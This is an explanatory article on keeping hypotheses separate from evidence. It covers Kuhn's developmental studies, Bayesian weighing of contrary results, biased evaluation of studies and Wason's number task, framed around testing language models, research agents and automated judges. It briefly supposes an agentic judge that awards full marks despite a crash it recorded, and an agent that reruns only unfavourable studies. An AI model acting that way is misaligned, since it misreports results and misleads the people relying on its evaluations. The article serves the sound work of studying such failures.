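# Whether language models and automated evaluators keep hypotheses separate from evidence

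## What does it mean to keep a hypothesis separate from the evidence?

Theory-evidence coordination is the skill of thinking of a claim and the observations that bear on it as two separate things, and then relating one to the other. Science and much of ordinary life depend on it. The term comes from Deanna Kuhn, a developmental psychologist at Teachers College, Columbia University, who has studied the skill in children, teenagers and adults since the 1980s. Researchers now give comparable tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to automated systems that carry out research or grade it.

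Kuhn and Pearsall (2000), in *Developmental Origins of Scientific Thinking*, describe a simple case of failing to separate a hypothesis from the evidence. They showed young children pictures of a race between two runners, one of whom wore fancy running shoes. In the last picture, a runner holds a trophy and grins. When asked "How do you know he won?", four-year-olds often replied, "Because he has fast sneakers." The sneakers explain the win, but they aren't evidence that it happened, because he could have worn them and lost. The children could have cited the trophy instead.

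### A theory as an object of thought

Kuhn and Pearsall use "theory" for any claim that some observation could show to be false, from "this plant died" to a full account of photosynthesis. Researchers in most other fields would call such a claim a hypothesis. Evidence is an observation that bears on the hypothesis and that one can describe without assuming the hypothesis is true. The trophy is evidence in this sense, and so is the observation that a plant has turned brown and stopped growing.

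On this account, a person who coordinates a claim with evidence must understand that the claim could be false, that evidence is how to find out, and that claims and evidence are different kinds of thing. Children learn early that a claim can be false. Three-year-olds who know that a candy box holds pencils expect a newcomer to know it too, as if beliefs simply copied the world, but by about four they understand that someone can believe something false. Children take longer to learn to tell a claim apart from the evidence for it, and the answer about the sneakers doesn't make that distinction.

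Kuhn argued in 1989 that these skills are the most central and general ones in scientific thinking. In *Science as Argument* (1993), Kuhn says they require a person to be able to treat a theory as an object of cognition, something to examine, doubt and compare with rivals. A person who can't do this takes the theory to be simply how things are, so nothing can count against it. In *What is Scientific Thinking and How Does it Develop?* (2010), Kuhn describes young children as thinking with their theories rather than about them. Their theories still change, but as Kuhn, Garcia-Mila and colleagues point out in *Strategies of Knowledge Acquisition* (1995), when a person does not represent theory and evidence as distinct, new evidence can change the theory without the person's conscious control.

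For Kuhn, people can meet this standard and still keep a theory that a result contradicts, as long as they take in the result and work out what it implies for the theory. Whether they were wise to keep it is a separate question, and some critics think that the experiments penalised sensible caution.

### What the experiments found

The race was one of six items in Kuhn and Pearsall's study. In another, a boy climbs a tree and then sits on the ground holding his knee. Children often said they knew he had fallen "because he wasn't holding on carefully". Fifteen four-year-olds gave evidence unprompted on an average of 1.4 of the six items, and six of the children never did. When a child offered an explanation instead, the experimenters asked "How can you be sure this is what happened?", which raised the average only to 1.87. Sixteen six-year-olds averaged 3.5 before this question and 4.19 after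 it. Eight adults scored six out of six.

The groups are small and their scores overlap. One four-year-old scored five, and three six-year-olds scored one. The younger children may also have heard "how do you know?" as "why?". The follow-up question partly addresses this, because it was about certainty rather than causes, and it led to evidence in only seven more of the four-year-olds' 90 answers. Four-year-olds can answer some questions of this form, for example by saying that they know an animal is a zebra because it has stripes. The confusion arises when the scene contains a good explanation as well as the evidence.

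Adults have no trouble with the trophy example, but they have more trouble when the claim is about what causes what. *The Development of Scientific Thinking Skills*, the 1988 book by Kuhn, Eric Amsel and Michael O'Loughlin, examined how people handle such claims. Zimmerman (2005), in *The Development of Scientific Reasoning Skills*, describes its method in detail. The researchers first asked sixth-graders, ninth-graders and adults which of 35 foods affect whether a person catches a cold. For each participant, they then chose two foods the person thought mattered and two the person thought did not. Next they presented findings, case by case, in which one food from each pair went along with colds and the other did not. Each participant therefore saw two results that fitted their beliefs and two that contradicted them.

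As the cases accumulated, the researchers asked what the findings showed about each food. They scored an answer as evidence-based if it mentioned the pattern (the sick children ate chocolate cake and the healthy ones ate carrot cake), and as theory-based if it drew on the person's existing beliefs (chocolate cake has a lot of sugar). Other studies in the book included third-graders and used tennis balls that differed in colour, texture, ridges and size. Performance rose steadily from childhood to adulthood, but even the adults scored below the maximum.

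Some participants ignored or distorted the contrary results. One ninth-grader saw repeated cases where the type of breakfast roll went along with colds but would not acknowledge the pattern, saying of the rolls, "They just taste different." *The Development of Evidence Evaluation Skills* (Amsel and Brock, 1996) describes participants who read the data selectively. When the data showed no relationship between a food and colds, they defended their belief in a link by pointing only to the cases where both were present.

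Some participants instead changed their theory without noticing. Another ninth-grade boy had said that it made no difference whether people ate mustard or ketchup. The data then showed few colds among the children who ate mustard and many among those who ate ketchup. He came to believe that the relish mattered, but his reason was that mustard has more ingredients, and he kept refining this explanation as the interview continued. When the researchers asked participants to recall their original beliefs, they often reported a theory that matched the evidence instead of the one they had started with. Grotzer writes in *Learning to Reason about Evidence and Explanations* that people tended to adjust a theory in this way when they believed it only moderately. Revising a theory to fit the results is desirable, but Kuhn objected that these people never considered the old theory and the results together,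 and so could not have checked one against the other.

That may be a failure of reasoning, or only of explaining oneself. Merry Bullock and colleagues found in 1992 that most second- and third-graders judged correctly from simple data whether a factor mattered, even against their prior belief, but only a minority cited the data as their reason. Bullock concluded that the children reasoned soundly and that the habit of justification came later. Amsel and Brock suggest that the children may instead have formed a new belief to account for the data, as the boy with the mustard did, and reported that belief. Both explanations predict the same judgement, so a correct judgement cannot show which one is right.

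Amsel and Brock therefore made the task easier and the prior beliefs stronger. They showed 162 schoolchildren and 76 adults small sets of healthy or sick plants that had or had not received sunlight, or had or had not stood beside a lucky charm, a four-leaf clover. All the participants already believed that sunlight affects plant health and charms do not, but they were asked to judge from the plants alone. College students came closest to doing so. When health was perfectly correlated with the charm, the children still leaned, on average, towards saying that the charm had no effect, and when health was unrelated to sunlight, they still leaned towards saying that sunlight had an effect. It was reasonable for the children to keep their beliefs, since a few plants are weak evidence against such well-founded ones, but they could not report what conclusion the plants alone supported.

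Sodian, Zaitchik and Carey (1991), in *Young Children's Differentiation of Hypothetical Beliefs from Evidence*, instead removed the prior belief. In their story, two brothers disagree about whether a mouse in their house, which they never see, is big or small. They can leave food overnight in a box with a large opening, which lets a mouse of either size eat, or in one with a small opening, which would show the mouse's size because only a small mouse could reach the food. When asked how the brothers could find out the mouse's size, 11 of 20 first-graders and 12 of 14 second-graders chose the small opening. Guessing would also produce about ten correct choices out of 20, but Zimmerman reports that over half of the first-graders answered the whole series of questions correctly and justified their answers, which is harder to do by luck.

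Kuhn and Pearsall doubted that this shows children grasp the difference between theory and evidence. They argue that nobody is likely to confuse a mouse with a box, and that the child only has to pick the more informative of two tests. A two-year-old who thinks there is a ghost in the closet knows that opening the door will settle the matter, without having any idea of a hypothesis. The disagreement is partly about what the words mean. Still, the mouse experiment shows that children of seven or eight can choose a decisive test when an adult supplies both hypotheses and the children favour neither. It did not test how they would do with a hypothesis of their own.

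People vary in how well they separate their own hypotheses from the evidence. Kuhn interviewed 160 people, from ninth-graders to people in their sixties, about why prisoners return to crime, why children fail at school and what causes unemployment. Averaged over the topics, about 40 per cent gave genuine evidence for their theory, meaning anything distinct from the theory that bore on whether it was correct, however weakly. Many of the rest offered what Kuhn calls pseudoevidence, a plausible story of how the cause might produce the effect. About 60 per cent could produce an alternative theory, and about half could say what would show that they were wrong. One person who couldn't said, "If I knew the evidence that I'm wrong, I wouldn't say what I'm saying." Education made a significant difference, but age did not. Parole officers reasoned no better about crime than about the other topics.

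People's preference for explanation persists even when they are given the evidence. *How Do People Know?* (Kuhn, 2001) describes a study that compared two arguments that advertising makes teenagers smoke. One described how attractive the man in the advertisement looks, and the other reported that smoking fell after a ban on television advertising. Participants ranged from eighth-graders to beginning graduate students. Depending on the group, between 11 and 76 per cent said that the strength of the second kind of argument is that it reports something that happened. At most 26 per cent in any group remarked that an explanation might be wrong. Kuhn and Modrek also found that a cross section of adults used explanation in place of evidence, with little improvement by age. The National Research Council's *Taking Science to School* (2007) reports that children are better at scientific reasoning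 than researchers first suspected, and adults are worse.

Kuhn and colleagues followed preadolescents and community-college adults through two sessions a week for ten weeks and found that both groups routinely mixed valid and invalid strategies. A single test can therefore misrepresent what a person can do, which matters for anyone testing whether people or machines keep hypotheses separate from evidence.

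### The same requirement in numbers

Probability theory gives the separation of hypothesis and evidence an exact form. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence. The prior is the probability of H before E comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule states that P(H given E) equals P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E). The same holds for the claim that H is false, and dividing one equation by the other removes P(E):

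posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. How probable a person thought H was before seeing the evidence goes into the prior odds. Neither that judgment nor any wish for H to be true should affect the likelihood ratio.

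Suppose a team gives a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that a drug works, then runs a trial that finds no effect. This result would occur in 20 per cent of trials if the drug worked and 80 per cent if it did not, a likelihood ratio of 1/4. That changes the odds from 4 to 1 to 1 to 1, so the team should lower its probability to 0.5. A colleague who is fond of the drug treats the same result as weaker evidence against it, reasoning that the dose may have been low and that such a trial might miss a real effect 40 per cent of the time. That makes the likelihood ratio 1/2 and the new odds 2 to 1, so the colleague's probability falls only to 0.67.

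The excuse about the dose may be good, in which case 1/2 is the right figure for everybody. The colleague's mistake is adopting it because the result was unwelcome, which counts the prior twice, once as a prior and again in reading the result. A fair check is whether the colleague would have worried as much about the dose with no stake in the drug. An honest sceptic who starts at 0.2 applies the ratio of 1/4 to odds of 1 to 4 and ends at about 0.06. The sceptic and the team still disagree about the drug, but they agree about what the trial showed.

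Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, commonly measured in decibans by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm. The team's prior odds are about +6 decibans and the trial adds about −6, giving a total of zero, or even odds. The table shows four readers who all start at a probability of 0.8 and see either one such trial or five independent ones.

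| How the reader takes each trial | Likelihood ratio used | Decibans per trial | Probability after one trial | Probability after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its proper weight | 1/4 | −6 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| Shaded towards the hypothesis | 1/2 | −3 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Ignored | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Taken as support | 2 | +3 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

A reader who treats failed trials as slightly more favorable to a hypothesis than they are still learns from them, but more slowly. A reader who ignores them learns nothing, however many there are, and one who counts them as support becomes more confident in the hypothesis with each failure.

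Kuhn's observations fit this scheme fairly well. The sneakers belong to the prior because they make it more likely beforehand that their owner will win, while the trophy has a very large likelihood ratio because losers seldom hold one. The denominator of that ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. To estimate it, a person has to imagine that the hypothesis is false, and about half of the people in Kuhn's interviews about crime, school failure and unemployment got stuck at this step.

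### Four points at which separation can fail

A hypothesis can influence how evidence is handled at four points: choosing what to test, registering a result, weighing it, and letting it change the conclusion. Kuhn's phases of investigation (inquiry, analysis, inference and argument) cover much the same steps but divide them somewhat differently.

A badly chosen test limits what any result can show. Food will disappear from the box with the large opening whether the mouse is big or small, so its disappearance has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of the mouse's size. Kuhn found that the least advanced participants, when asked to find out what makes a model boat go fast, tried to build the fastest boat instead. Others left factors they believed were irrelevant out of their experiments, so they never saw the evidence that those factors mattered. Wason's rule-discovery task, a 1960 puzzle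 about number sequences, is the classic demonstration of people mainly testing cases they expect to fit their hypothesis.

Registering a result means recording it in a form that does not already contain the theory. The boy with the breakfast rolls failed to do this, and so did Jamie, an 11-year-old in Kuhn's account. Jamie's logbook was meant for recording experiments, but it contained assertions about why big wheels would make a car go slower. Professional scientists and college students mostly wrote down which features each car had and what happened.

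The likelihood ratio describes the weighing step, which is where the colleague with the favourite drug goes wrong. Some errors of weighing don't involve numbers. For example, a child who thinks that a muffler makes a car fast sees a fast car with a muffler and large wheels and counts it as proof, although the wheels alone might explain the speed. A better comparison keeps the large wheels and removes the muffler. If the car is just as fast, the result is strong evidence against the child's idea.

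A person can do all of this correctly and still not change the conclusion. Randy, another participant in Kuhn's account, believed for weeks that the muffler made cars faster. In the sixth session he designed a valid experiment, read it correctly and announced that the muffler made no difference. Then he looked at a third car, the fastest so far, which had a muffler, and said it might have helped that car "just a little bit".

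These four points are worth separating because the final answer rarely shows which of them went wrong. Someone who still gives the drug a probability of 0.8 may have avoided the trial, overlooked its result, explained it away, or accepted it without revising the probability, and fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. A correct final answer can also mislead, as the example of the boy with the mustard shows.

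### Language models, agents and evaluators

A language model is a program that takes text as input and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers train it first on large amounts of text, then on examples and feedback that make it answer questions and follow instructions. When researchers write about a model's beliefs, they usually mean the conclusions it states or the probabilities it gives when asked. The model receives the question, a suggested hypothesis, a table of results and its own earlier answers as parts of one long text. Labels may mark where each passage came from, but the model may still treat a guess as it would an observation.

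A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps give researchers something like the justifications that Kuhn collected. But, as Bullock's findings suggest about children, a stated reason may differ from the actual basis of a judgement.

A research agent is a language model that works in a loop. It might receive a dataset and a question, write some analysis code, run it, read the output, decide what to try next, and eventually report a conclusion. The scaffold is the software around the model that formats the prompts, runs the code or other tools the model calls for, and returns the results. A trace is the record of one run, including the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. All four points of failure can occur in a single trace, and a reader can often see where. But the scaffold can make failures harder to diagnose. If it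 cuts off a long output before the line with the contrary result, the agent will seem to have ignored a result that the model never received.

An automated evaluator, or judge, is a model that grades the output of another system. Developers use evaluators because people cannot read everything that models now produce. The hypothesis is that the answer under review is correct, and the evidence is whatever bears on that, such as a reference solution, a source document or the result of running a program. Some evaluators see only the text of the answer, while an agentic judge also has tools to open files and run code. If an agentic judge runs the code, notes that the code crashed and still awards full marks, its grade ignores the evidence it recorded.

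## When is it reasonable to discount evidence against a hypothesis?

A reasoner can reasonably keep a hypothesis after a contrary result, because the result may be wrong. Thermometers break, technicians mix up samples and researchers make errors in their code. Judging that a person or model resisted evidence unreasonably therefore requires a standard for how much resistance was justified.

### Using theory to decide which data to trust

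Barbara Koslowski, a developmental psychologist at Cornell University, argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1996) that Kuhn's experiments judged reasoning by the wrong standard. Kuhn and colleagues had scored participants on whether they cited the pattern in the data. But scientists don't accept every correlation as evidence of a cause, because many arise by chance or because something else causes both variables. They decide which correlations to take seriously partly by asking whether a plausible mechanism connects the two, and their knowledge of mechanisms is theory. Results in turn change which mechanisms they find plausible. Koslowski concluded that theory and evidence depend on each other, and that a person who set all theory aside would reason worse than a scientist does.

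On this view, the ninth-grader who would not accept that breakfast rolls had anything to do with colds may have had a good reason. It is not obvious how one kind of roll could cause more colds than another, and a few cases supplied by a psychologist are weak evidence that one does. The National Research Council likewise concluded that knowledge of a subject sometimes hinders reasoning about it but often helps. Zimmerman and Klahr, in *Development of Scientific Thinking*, note that some researchers design tasks where prior knowledge is little help, while others study knowledge and method together because real scientific thinking combines them. Siegler and Liebert's 1975 experiment with an electric train was designed so that prior knowledge would not help. A secret switch stopped the train from running until a child had tried all 16 settings of four switches. No setting was more plausible than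 another, so a child who disregarded a result could not have used theory to justify doing so.

Kuhn's position withstands much of this objection because Kuhn asked participants what the findings showed, not what they themselves believed. A scientist who distrusts a correlation can report that it is in the data and then explain why it is probably an accident. The ninth-grader did neither. A person has to recognize a result before having any reason to doubt it, so reasonable discounting depends on the separation of hypothesis from evidence that Kuhn describes. Koslowski's objection does seem right about which conclusion a person should draw.

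### Where to put the blame for a failed prediction

Philosophers of science reached a similar view through logic. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a hypothesis rarely predicts anything without auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that nothing else is interfering. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone isn't enough to tell which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point in 1951 to all of a person's beliefs, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis.

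Astronomers have had mixed results from blaming a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption instead of the theory. In the 1840s, Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, dropped the assumption that all the planets were known, and calculated where another one must be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a theory that replaced Newton's. Le Verrier's reasoning was reasonable both times because each proposal was specific enough for astronomers to check with a telescope.

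In 1993, Clark Chinn and William Brewer sorted people's responses to anomalous data (results that contradict a theory) into seven kinds. The table applies their list to the team whose drug trial found no effect.

| Response | What the team might do | Accepts the result? | Changes its theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Leave the trial out of its report | No | No |
| Rejecting | Argue that the laboratory mixed up the samples | No | No |
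| Excluding | Argue that the trial concerned a different disease | Perhaps | No |
| Holding in abeyance | Accept the result and hope to explain it later | Yes | No |
| Reinterpreting | Argue that the patients were recovering anyway, which hid the benefit | Yes | No |
| Peripheral change | Conclude that the drug works only at higher doses | Yes | In part |
| Theory change | Conclude that the drug does not work | Yes | Yes |

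Ignoring the result is the only response that is always wrong. Rejecting it is correct if the laboratory really did mix up the samples. The list is useful for describing what someone did, but not for judging whether they had good reason to do it. It also treats theory change as a matter of kind rather than degree, although a team can hold a result in abeyance and still become less confident in its drug.

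### Judging a study by its conclusion

In the best-known experiment on how people treat unwelcome studies, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) selected 48 Stanford students from a survey of 151. Half favoured the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in neighbouring states, and the other compared rates before and after a change in the law. The researchers swapped the two studies' conclusions for half of the students.

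Guess and Coppock (2020), who repeated the experiment, report the original ratings. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the anti-deterrence study, and opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. The method each study used made little difference to these ratings. MacCoun (1998) quotes one supporter who praised the "carefully selected group of states" when the comparison of states favoured deterrence, and another who found "too many flaws in the picking of the states" when it did not.

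The students also reported how their belief in deterrence had changed, first after a short statement of each result and again after reading about the study's methods and the criticisms of them.

| What the students had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the pro-deterrence study | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| Result of the anti-deterrence study | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Details and criticisms of the pro-deterrence study | +0.7 | −1.0 |
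| Details and criticisms of the anti-deterrence study | +0.7 | −0.8 |

When the students had seen only a study's results, both groups moved in the direction of the evidence, but they moved further when it favoured their own side. Once they had read the details, each group reported moving towards its own side whichever study it was reading about. Lord, Ross and Lepper did not blame the students for rating the unwelcome study lower, since anyone should be suspicious of a report that a herb cures cancer. They faulted the students for using evidence they had already marked down to strengthen the belief that had led them to mark it down.

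The difference in ratings has held up better than the apparent polarization, in which each side becomes more extreme. Guess and Coppock gave the same materials to 118 people online in 2014 and found similar rating gaps, of 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents. Their participants also reported moving apart. But everyone in the 1979 design read both studies, so it had no comparison group for measuring either study's effect. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent. According to MacCoun, Kuhn and Lao found it just as often among people who wrote about or discussed the topic instead of reading the evidence.

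Scientists judge studies by their conclusions too. Koehler (1993) gave advanced graduate students weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then asked them to rate studies of high or low quality. They gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with the beliefs, and the difference was greater when the beliefs were strong. Koehler then sent a questionnaire about extrasensory perception to parapsychologists and sceptics. The blogger Ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, reports that 38 per cent of the 195 parapsychologists and 30 per cent of the 131 sceptics replied. Each respondent read about a telepathy experiment whose result was positive or negative and whose methods were good or bad, for example in how well they kept the sender and receiver apart. Both groups rated the experiment higher when its result agreed with their own view.

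MacCoun finds it intriguing that the effect was larger among the sceptics. According to Ersby, the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), which is weak evidence with about 39 sceptics. Even a real difference would not show that the sceptics were more biased, because someone who thinks telepathy nearly impossible has a strong reason to suspect a flaw in an experiment that seems to find it.

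Looking for flaws on only one side is harder to defend. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then judged them weaker. MacCoun describes a 1992 experiment in which Ditto and Lopez told some students that they had tested positive for a fictitious enzyme described as potentially dangerous. These students were more than twice as likely to repeat the test as students told they had tested negative. Repeating a surprising test is sensible, but the students who tested positive also rated the disease as less serious and more common, which doubts about the test would not justify.

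### How much doubt the numbers allow

Suppose a reader gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.95 and then sees a study that contradicts it. The reader thinks the study is reliable with probability 0.8, in which case it points to the truth 95 per cent of the time. Otherwise its result is a coin flip. The probability of a contrary result is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 if the hypothesis is true, and

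0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86 if it is false.

The likelihood ratio is 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.16, which is a weight of evidence of about −8 decibans. The reader's odds fall from 19:1 to about 3:1, a probability of 0.76.

The reader should also trust the study less. Given the reader's prior, a reliable study would contradict the hypothesis with probability 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. The probability that this study is reliable therefore drops to

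(0.8 × 0.095) ÷ (0.8 × 0.095 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.43.

A sceptic who starts at 0.05 and sees the same study should trust it more than before, at 0.88. So two people who reason perfectly can rate the same study very differently because of its conclusion, as Koehler's scientists did. The difference in ratings alone doesn't show that either of them is biased.

The same example shows how far it is reasonable to discount the study. If the believer investigated the study, the probability of the hypothesis would become 0.5 if the study proved reliable and return to 0.95 if it proved worthless. The figure of 0.76 is the average of these two values, weighted by their chances of 0.43 and 0.57. Staying at 0.95 would make sense only if the believer were certain that the study was worthless.

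A subtler mistake is to lower trust in the study to 0.43 because of its result, and then to update the prior of 0.95 on the same result as if trust had been 0.43 from the start. This gives 0.89 instead of 0.76 because it counts the prior twice, as the colleague with the favourite drug did.

A second contrary study should lower the believer's confidence in the hypothesis from 0.76 to 0.33 if its reliability is independent of the first study's. If both studies came from the same laboratory, and were either both reliable or both no more informative than coin flips, confidence should fall only to 0.56. How much a repeated experiment should change the belief therefore depends a good deal on whether it removes the reason for doubting the first one.

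Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, make a stronger claim, that mixed evidence can reasonably make both sides more confident in their own views. They prove that this can't happen when only the hypothesis affects the result and both sides agree on how it does. It can happen when another factor also affects the result, which restates Duhem's point about auxiliary assumptions in terms of probability.

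In one of their models, Alice thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the death penalty deters murder and a 0.8 probability that most experts disagree with her. If the experts are right, 90 per cent of studies find the truth. If they are wrong, researcher bias makes each study equally likely to find either result. Two studies will conflict half of the time when the experts are wrong but only 18 per cent of the time when they are right. A pair of conflicting studies is therefore evidence that the experts are wrong, and Alice's probability that the death penalty deters murder should rise to about 0.88. Bob, whose views are the reverse of Alice's, should go from 0.2 to 0.12 after seeing the same pair. A single study that contradicts Alice's view should still lower her probability to 0.67.

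Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students in 1979 reasoned like this, only that the data can't rule it out. They tested the idea on 417 people, who judged which of two classes of disease a patient had and then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result indicated a common disease and the other a rare disease from the opposite class. The result indicating the rare disease was more likely to be wrong, so people should have become surer of their first judgement. When the researchers prompted people to choose the more accurate test, 43 per cent became surer, against 22 per cent in a control group whose results gave no such clue. Without the prompt, the most common response was to become less certain. Some people evidently discount evidence for good reasons, though the experiment doesn't show that most do.

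In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst identifies a limit to this defence. Under the standard Bayesian assumptions, polarization that people can predict is irrational whatever their background beliefs. Those assumptions require a person's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Alice meets this requirement because she thinks a single study is equally likely to raise her probability to 0.93 or lower it to 0.67, which average to 0.8. Someone who expects to be more confident after any study violates the requirement. Dorst rejects the standard assumptions and argues that predictable polarization can be rational, so the limit applies only to those who accept them.

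Hahn and Harris (2014) object to the way psychologists infer harmful bias from single experiments. Leaning towards one answer can improve accuracy when that answer is usually right. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, and a test result is ten times as probable in the sick as in the healthy, a patient with that result still has only about a 9 per cent chance of being ill, so a doctor who leans towards "healthy" will be right more often. To establish that a bias is harmful, they argue, researchers must show that a way of judging is wrong on average across a wide range of situations, and that it reduces accuracy. Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment used one topic and invented findings, so it could not measure that loss of accuracy. A fair test of a language model likewise has to include cases where the contrary result is wrong, because otherwise a model that gives way to every objection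 would pass.

### Three checks for judging resistance

These arguments yield three checks to apply to a person or a machine that discounts a result.

The result should still lower confidence in the hypothesis. This can happen without changing the verdict, since someone who goes from 0.95 to 0.76 will answer "yes" both times. The drop can also be tiny in percentage points when the prior is very high. The study in the example lowers a prior of 0.9999 only to 0.9994, although the odds fall by the same factor of six. Researchers therefore learn more by asking for probabilities before and after the result and comparing the odds. Keeping exactly the same probability is reasonable only if there is independent proof that the result is worthless, such as a log showing that the instrument was switched off.

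The reasoner should also state the doubt and follow it up. If the sample may have been too small, a person or a research agent can calculate what size of effect the study could have detected, or collect more data. When nobody can check the doubt, an honest report includes both the result and the reason for doubting it, so that readers can decide whether they agree with the reason.

Finally, favourable results should be checked as carefully as unfavourable ones, and a flaw should count equally against either. The trust placed in them may still differ, so the believer in the example may properly give 0.88 to a study that agrees and 0.43 to one that doesn't. Suppose that an agent tests false hypotheses with studies like the one in the example, and 14 per cent come out favourable by mistake. If the agent repeats every unfavourable study once, independently, and keeps only the second result, 26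 per cent of the hypotheses will pass, even though each repeat may look like ordinary care.

Reversing a study's result while keeping its method the same can expose a double standard. MacCoun reports that Lord and colleagues used a version of this in 1985, when they asked people to consider how they would have rated a study if it had found the opposite. This eliminated the bias in their ratings, but telling people to be unbiased did not.

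## Do language models look for evidence that could prove them wrong?

Someone who weighs every result honestly can still reach a wrong conclusion by choosing uninformative tests, like the food box with an opening that fits a mouse of either size. Psychologists have studied this problem mostly with a number puzzle from 1960, and researchers now give language models versions of that puzzle.

### A short game with three numbers

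Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover it, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fitted. They announced a rule once they felt highly confident. If it was wrong, they carried on, for up to 45 minutes. The table shows the attempts of one student, a 19-year-old in her first year.

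| Triples she tried | Did they fit? | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24, 1 3 5 | Yes, all four | Start anywhere and add two each time |
| 2 6 10, 1 50 99 | Yes, both | The middle number is the average of the other two |
| 3 10 17, 0 3 6 | Yes, both | The gaps between neighbours are equal |
| 12 8 4 | No | Add the same number each time |
| 1 4 9 | Yes | Any three numbers in order of magnitude |

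Her last answer, "any three increasing numbers", was right. Her first eight triples all went up in equal steps, so they fitted both the true rule and the rule she was about to announce. Her first triple to go up in unequal steps was 1 4 9, and the "yes" it received disproved all four of her earlier rules. A "no" to a triple such as 6 4 2 would not have disproved "add two each time", because that rule also predicts a "no".

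A 25-year-old student announced the correct rule on her first attempt, after nine minutes. She also began with even steps, but then tried triples such as 6 4 2, 2 6 8 and 1 17 23, dropping features of her guess one by one.

Of the 29 students, six were right the first time they announced a rule, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. In all, 21 eventually found the rule. The six had tried an average of eight triples before their first announcement, and the 22 had tried 3.7. To measure how the students tested their ideas, Wason compared the reason a student wrote down for each triple with that triple and all the later ones, then divided the number of incompatible triples by the number of compatible ones. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no incompatible triples.

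After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next triple they tested still fitted that rule in 16 of 31 cases. One student announced that the middle number was the mean of the outer two, and later restated the same rule by saying that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two. She gave up after 45 minutes. Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a task does not look scientific. He acknowledged that some students may have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6, as in the number-series questions of intelligence tests, but he thought this could not explain the nine who announced two or more wrong rules.

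### When a positive test is the right one

Wason's puzzle makes the students' strategy look worse than it usually is. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call a test positive if it examines a case that should fit the hypothesis, and negative if the case should not fit. They agree that people favour positive tests, but whether this is a mistake depends on how the hypothesis, H, relates to the true rule, R. The table uses "increasing by two" as H.

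| How H relates to R | Example of R | Can a positive test refute H? | Can a negative test refute H? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is narrower | Any increasing numbers | No | Yes |
| H is broader | Consecutive even numbers | Yes | No |
| They partly overlap | Three even numbers | Yes | Yes |
| They share no cases | Decreasing numbers | Yes | Yes |
| They are the same | Increasing by two | No | No |

Wason chose a very broad rule and an opening example that suggests narrow ones, so nearly all the students were in the first row, where positive tests are useless. In the second row, only positive tests can refute H. If the rule is "consecutive even numbers", the triple 1 3 5 fits H and gets a "no", which refutes it, while no triple outside H can get a "yes". The hypothesis of the student in the first table, "the gaps are equal", partly overlapped the rule. Taken literally, it also covers falling sequences,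 so 12 8 4 was a positive test of it and got a "no".

A tester seldom knows which row applies, but can estimate which kind of test is more likely to expose an error. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 stars have planets, and that an astronomer's hypothesis picks out 100 stars, 60 of them correctly. Looking at a star that the hypothesis picks out will refute it 40 per cent of the time. Of the other 900 stars, 40 have planets, so looking at one of those will refute it only 4.4 per cent of the time. When H and R each cover a share p of all cases, H wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out, but it spreads the first group over p of the cases and the second over 1 − p. The ratio of the two chances is therefore

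chance that a positive test refutes H ÷ chance that a negative test refutes H = (1 − p) ÷ p

which is 9 for the stars. Most things that people try to explain, such as a disease or a fault in a machine, are uncommon, so positive tests are often the better choice. The formula assumes that H is about the right size, and in Wason's puzzle it isn't. About one triple in six is increasing, but far fewer increase by exactly two.

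Which cases to check also depends on which error would do more harm. An employer who mainly fears hiring an incompetent person should check on the people the selection rule accepts, while a doctor trying to contain an infectious disease should check on the people diagnosed as not having it.

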